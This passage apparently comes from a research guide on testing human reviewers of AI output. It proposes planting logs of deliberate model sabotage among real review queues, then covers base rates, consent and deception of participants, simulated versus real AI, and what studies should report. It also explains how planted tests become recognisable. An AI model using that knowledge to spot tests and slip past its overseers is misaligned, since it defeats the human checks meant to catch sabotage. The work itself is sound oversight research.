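There is a serious risk that overseers will recognize planted tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well on the tests and miss real weapons. Tests can also damage relations with staff. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2018) describes how a change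 to the system at one airport had unforeseen effects that could increase workers' resistance.

A company could plant tests for people who review AI output in much the same way. It would have models carry out known acts of sabotage in a closed environment, then add the resulting logs or permission requests to reviewers' normal queues. The software would have to block any harmful action regardless of the reviewer's answer, and reveal the test immediately so that nobody wasted time investigating it. Adding logs of model behavior that experts had confirmed was honest would also let the company measure the false-alarm rate, which the airport data lacked.

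Measuring individual reviewers this way would be slow. Someone who reviews 50 logs a day, 3% of them planted, would take 67 working days to see 100 planted logs. Most companies would do better to pool the results and measure a whole team. They would also have to replace the planted logs often and match them to real ones in style, or reviewers would learn to recognise them.

The tests also change the hit rate they are meant to measure. If one real item in 1,000 is deceptive and 3% of the queue is planted, reviewers see about 30 times as much deception as they would without the tests, and their hit rate might fall if the tests stopped. Occasional tests of another kind, like the airport's smuggling attempts, would help show whether reviewers can catch anything besides the usual planted cases.

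### Raising stakes without doing harm

Researchers can't reasonably ask crowd workers on £15 an hour to risk a month's wages. With very large rewards, workers don't risk losing money, but those who need it may join a study they would otherwise refuse. Falsely telling judges, for example, that a missed sabotage will shut down a hospital could distress those who believe it and would have little effect on those who don't.

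It is usually better to study people who already have real responsibility. They can agree in advance to be tested without knowing when. But employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, so researchers should not share individual results with managers unless everyone has agreed.

In *The AI behind the curtain*, Collins (2026) explains that experimental economists effectively ban telling participants anything false, while psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction often deceive them. One reason for the ban is that people who learn they were deceived may be less trusting in later experiments. This is a particular problem in studies of AI deception, because crowd workers who expect tricks may call more transcripts deceptive. Researchers can often withhold a study's purpose without lying about it. If an AI system has to mislead participants directly, the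 researchers should correct any false beliefs afterwards.

### Real and simulated AI

Many experiments on how people work with AI don't use an AI. Collins describes one in which participants received advice about food from a "simulated AI" so that the researchers could control its errors. In a different experiment, researchers told people that a real model was 85% accurate, then showed them predictions that were right only 58.3% of the time. Those participants had good reason to trust the model, so it would be a mistake to call their trust irrational.

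Researchers have less reason to use people in place of AI systems now that language models are capable enough to debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an early call for experiments on human judges of AI, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed that people play the part of AI debaters because the models of the time weren't capable enough.

A simulated AI can still be useful for studying how people respond to an alarm, because the researchers can choose exactly when the alarm is wrong. It is a poor way to measure how well people detect an AI's deception, because any clues in the messages come from the person who wrote them. Researchers can keep most of the control they want by recording a real model's outputs in advance and showing the same ones to every judge.

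### What to report about the judges

Readers can judge whether a result might apply to overseers only if they know who the judges were and what they were doing. Every study should report:

- how the researchers recruited and screened the judges, and how many they excluded
- what the judges knew about the subject and about AI systems, preferably from a test
- the base pay, the exact rule for any bonus or penalty, and average earnings
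- what a miss and a false alarm cost the judge and anyone else
- whether the judges knew they were looking for deception, and what they knew about how common it was
- how much time they had and took, and which tools they used, including AI
- how many judgments each judge made, on how many transcripts from how many AI systems
- the hit rate and false-alarm rate, with margins of error that allow for differences between judges and between transcripts
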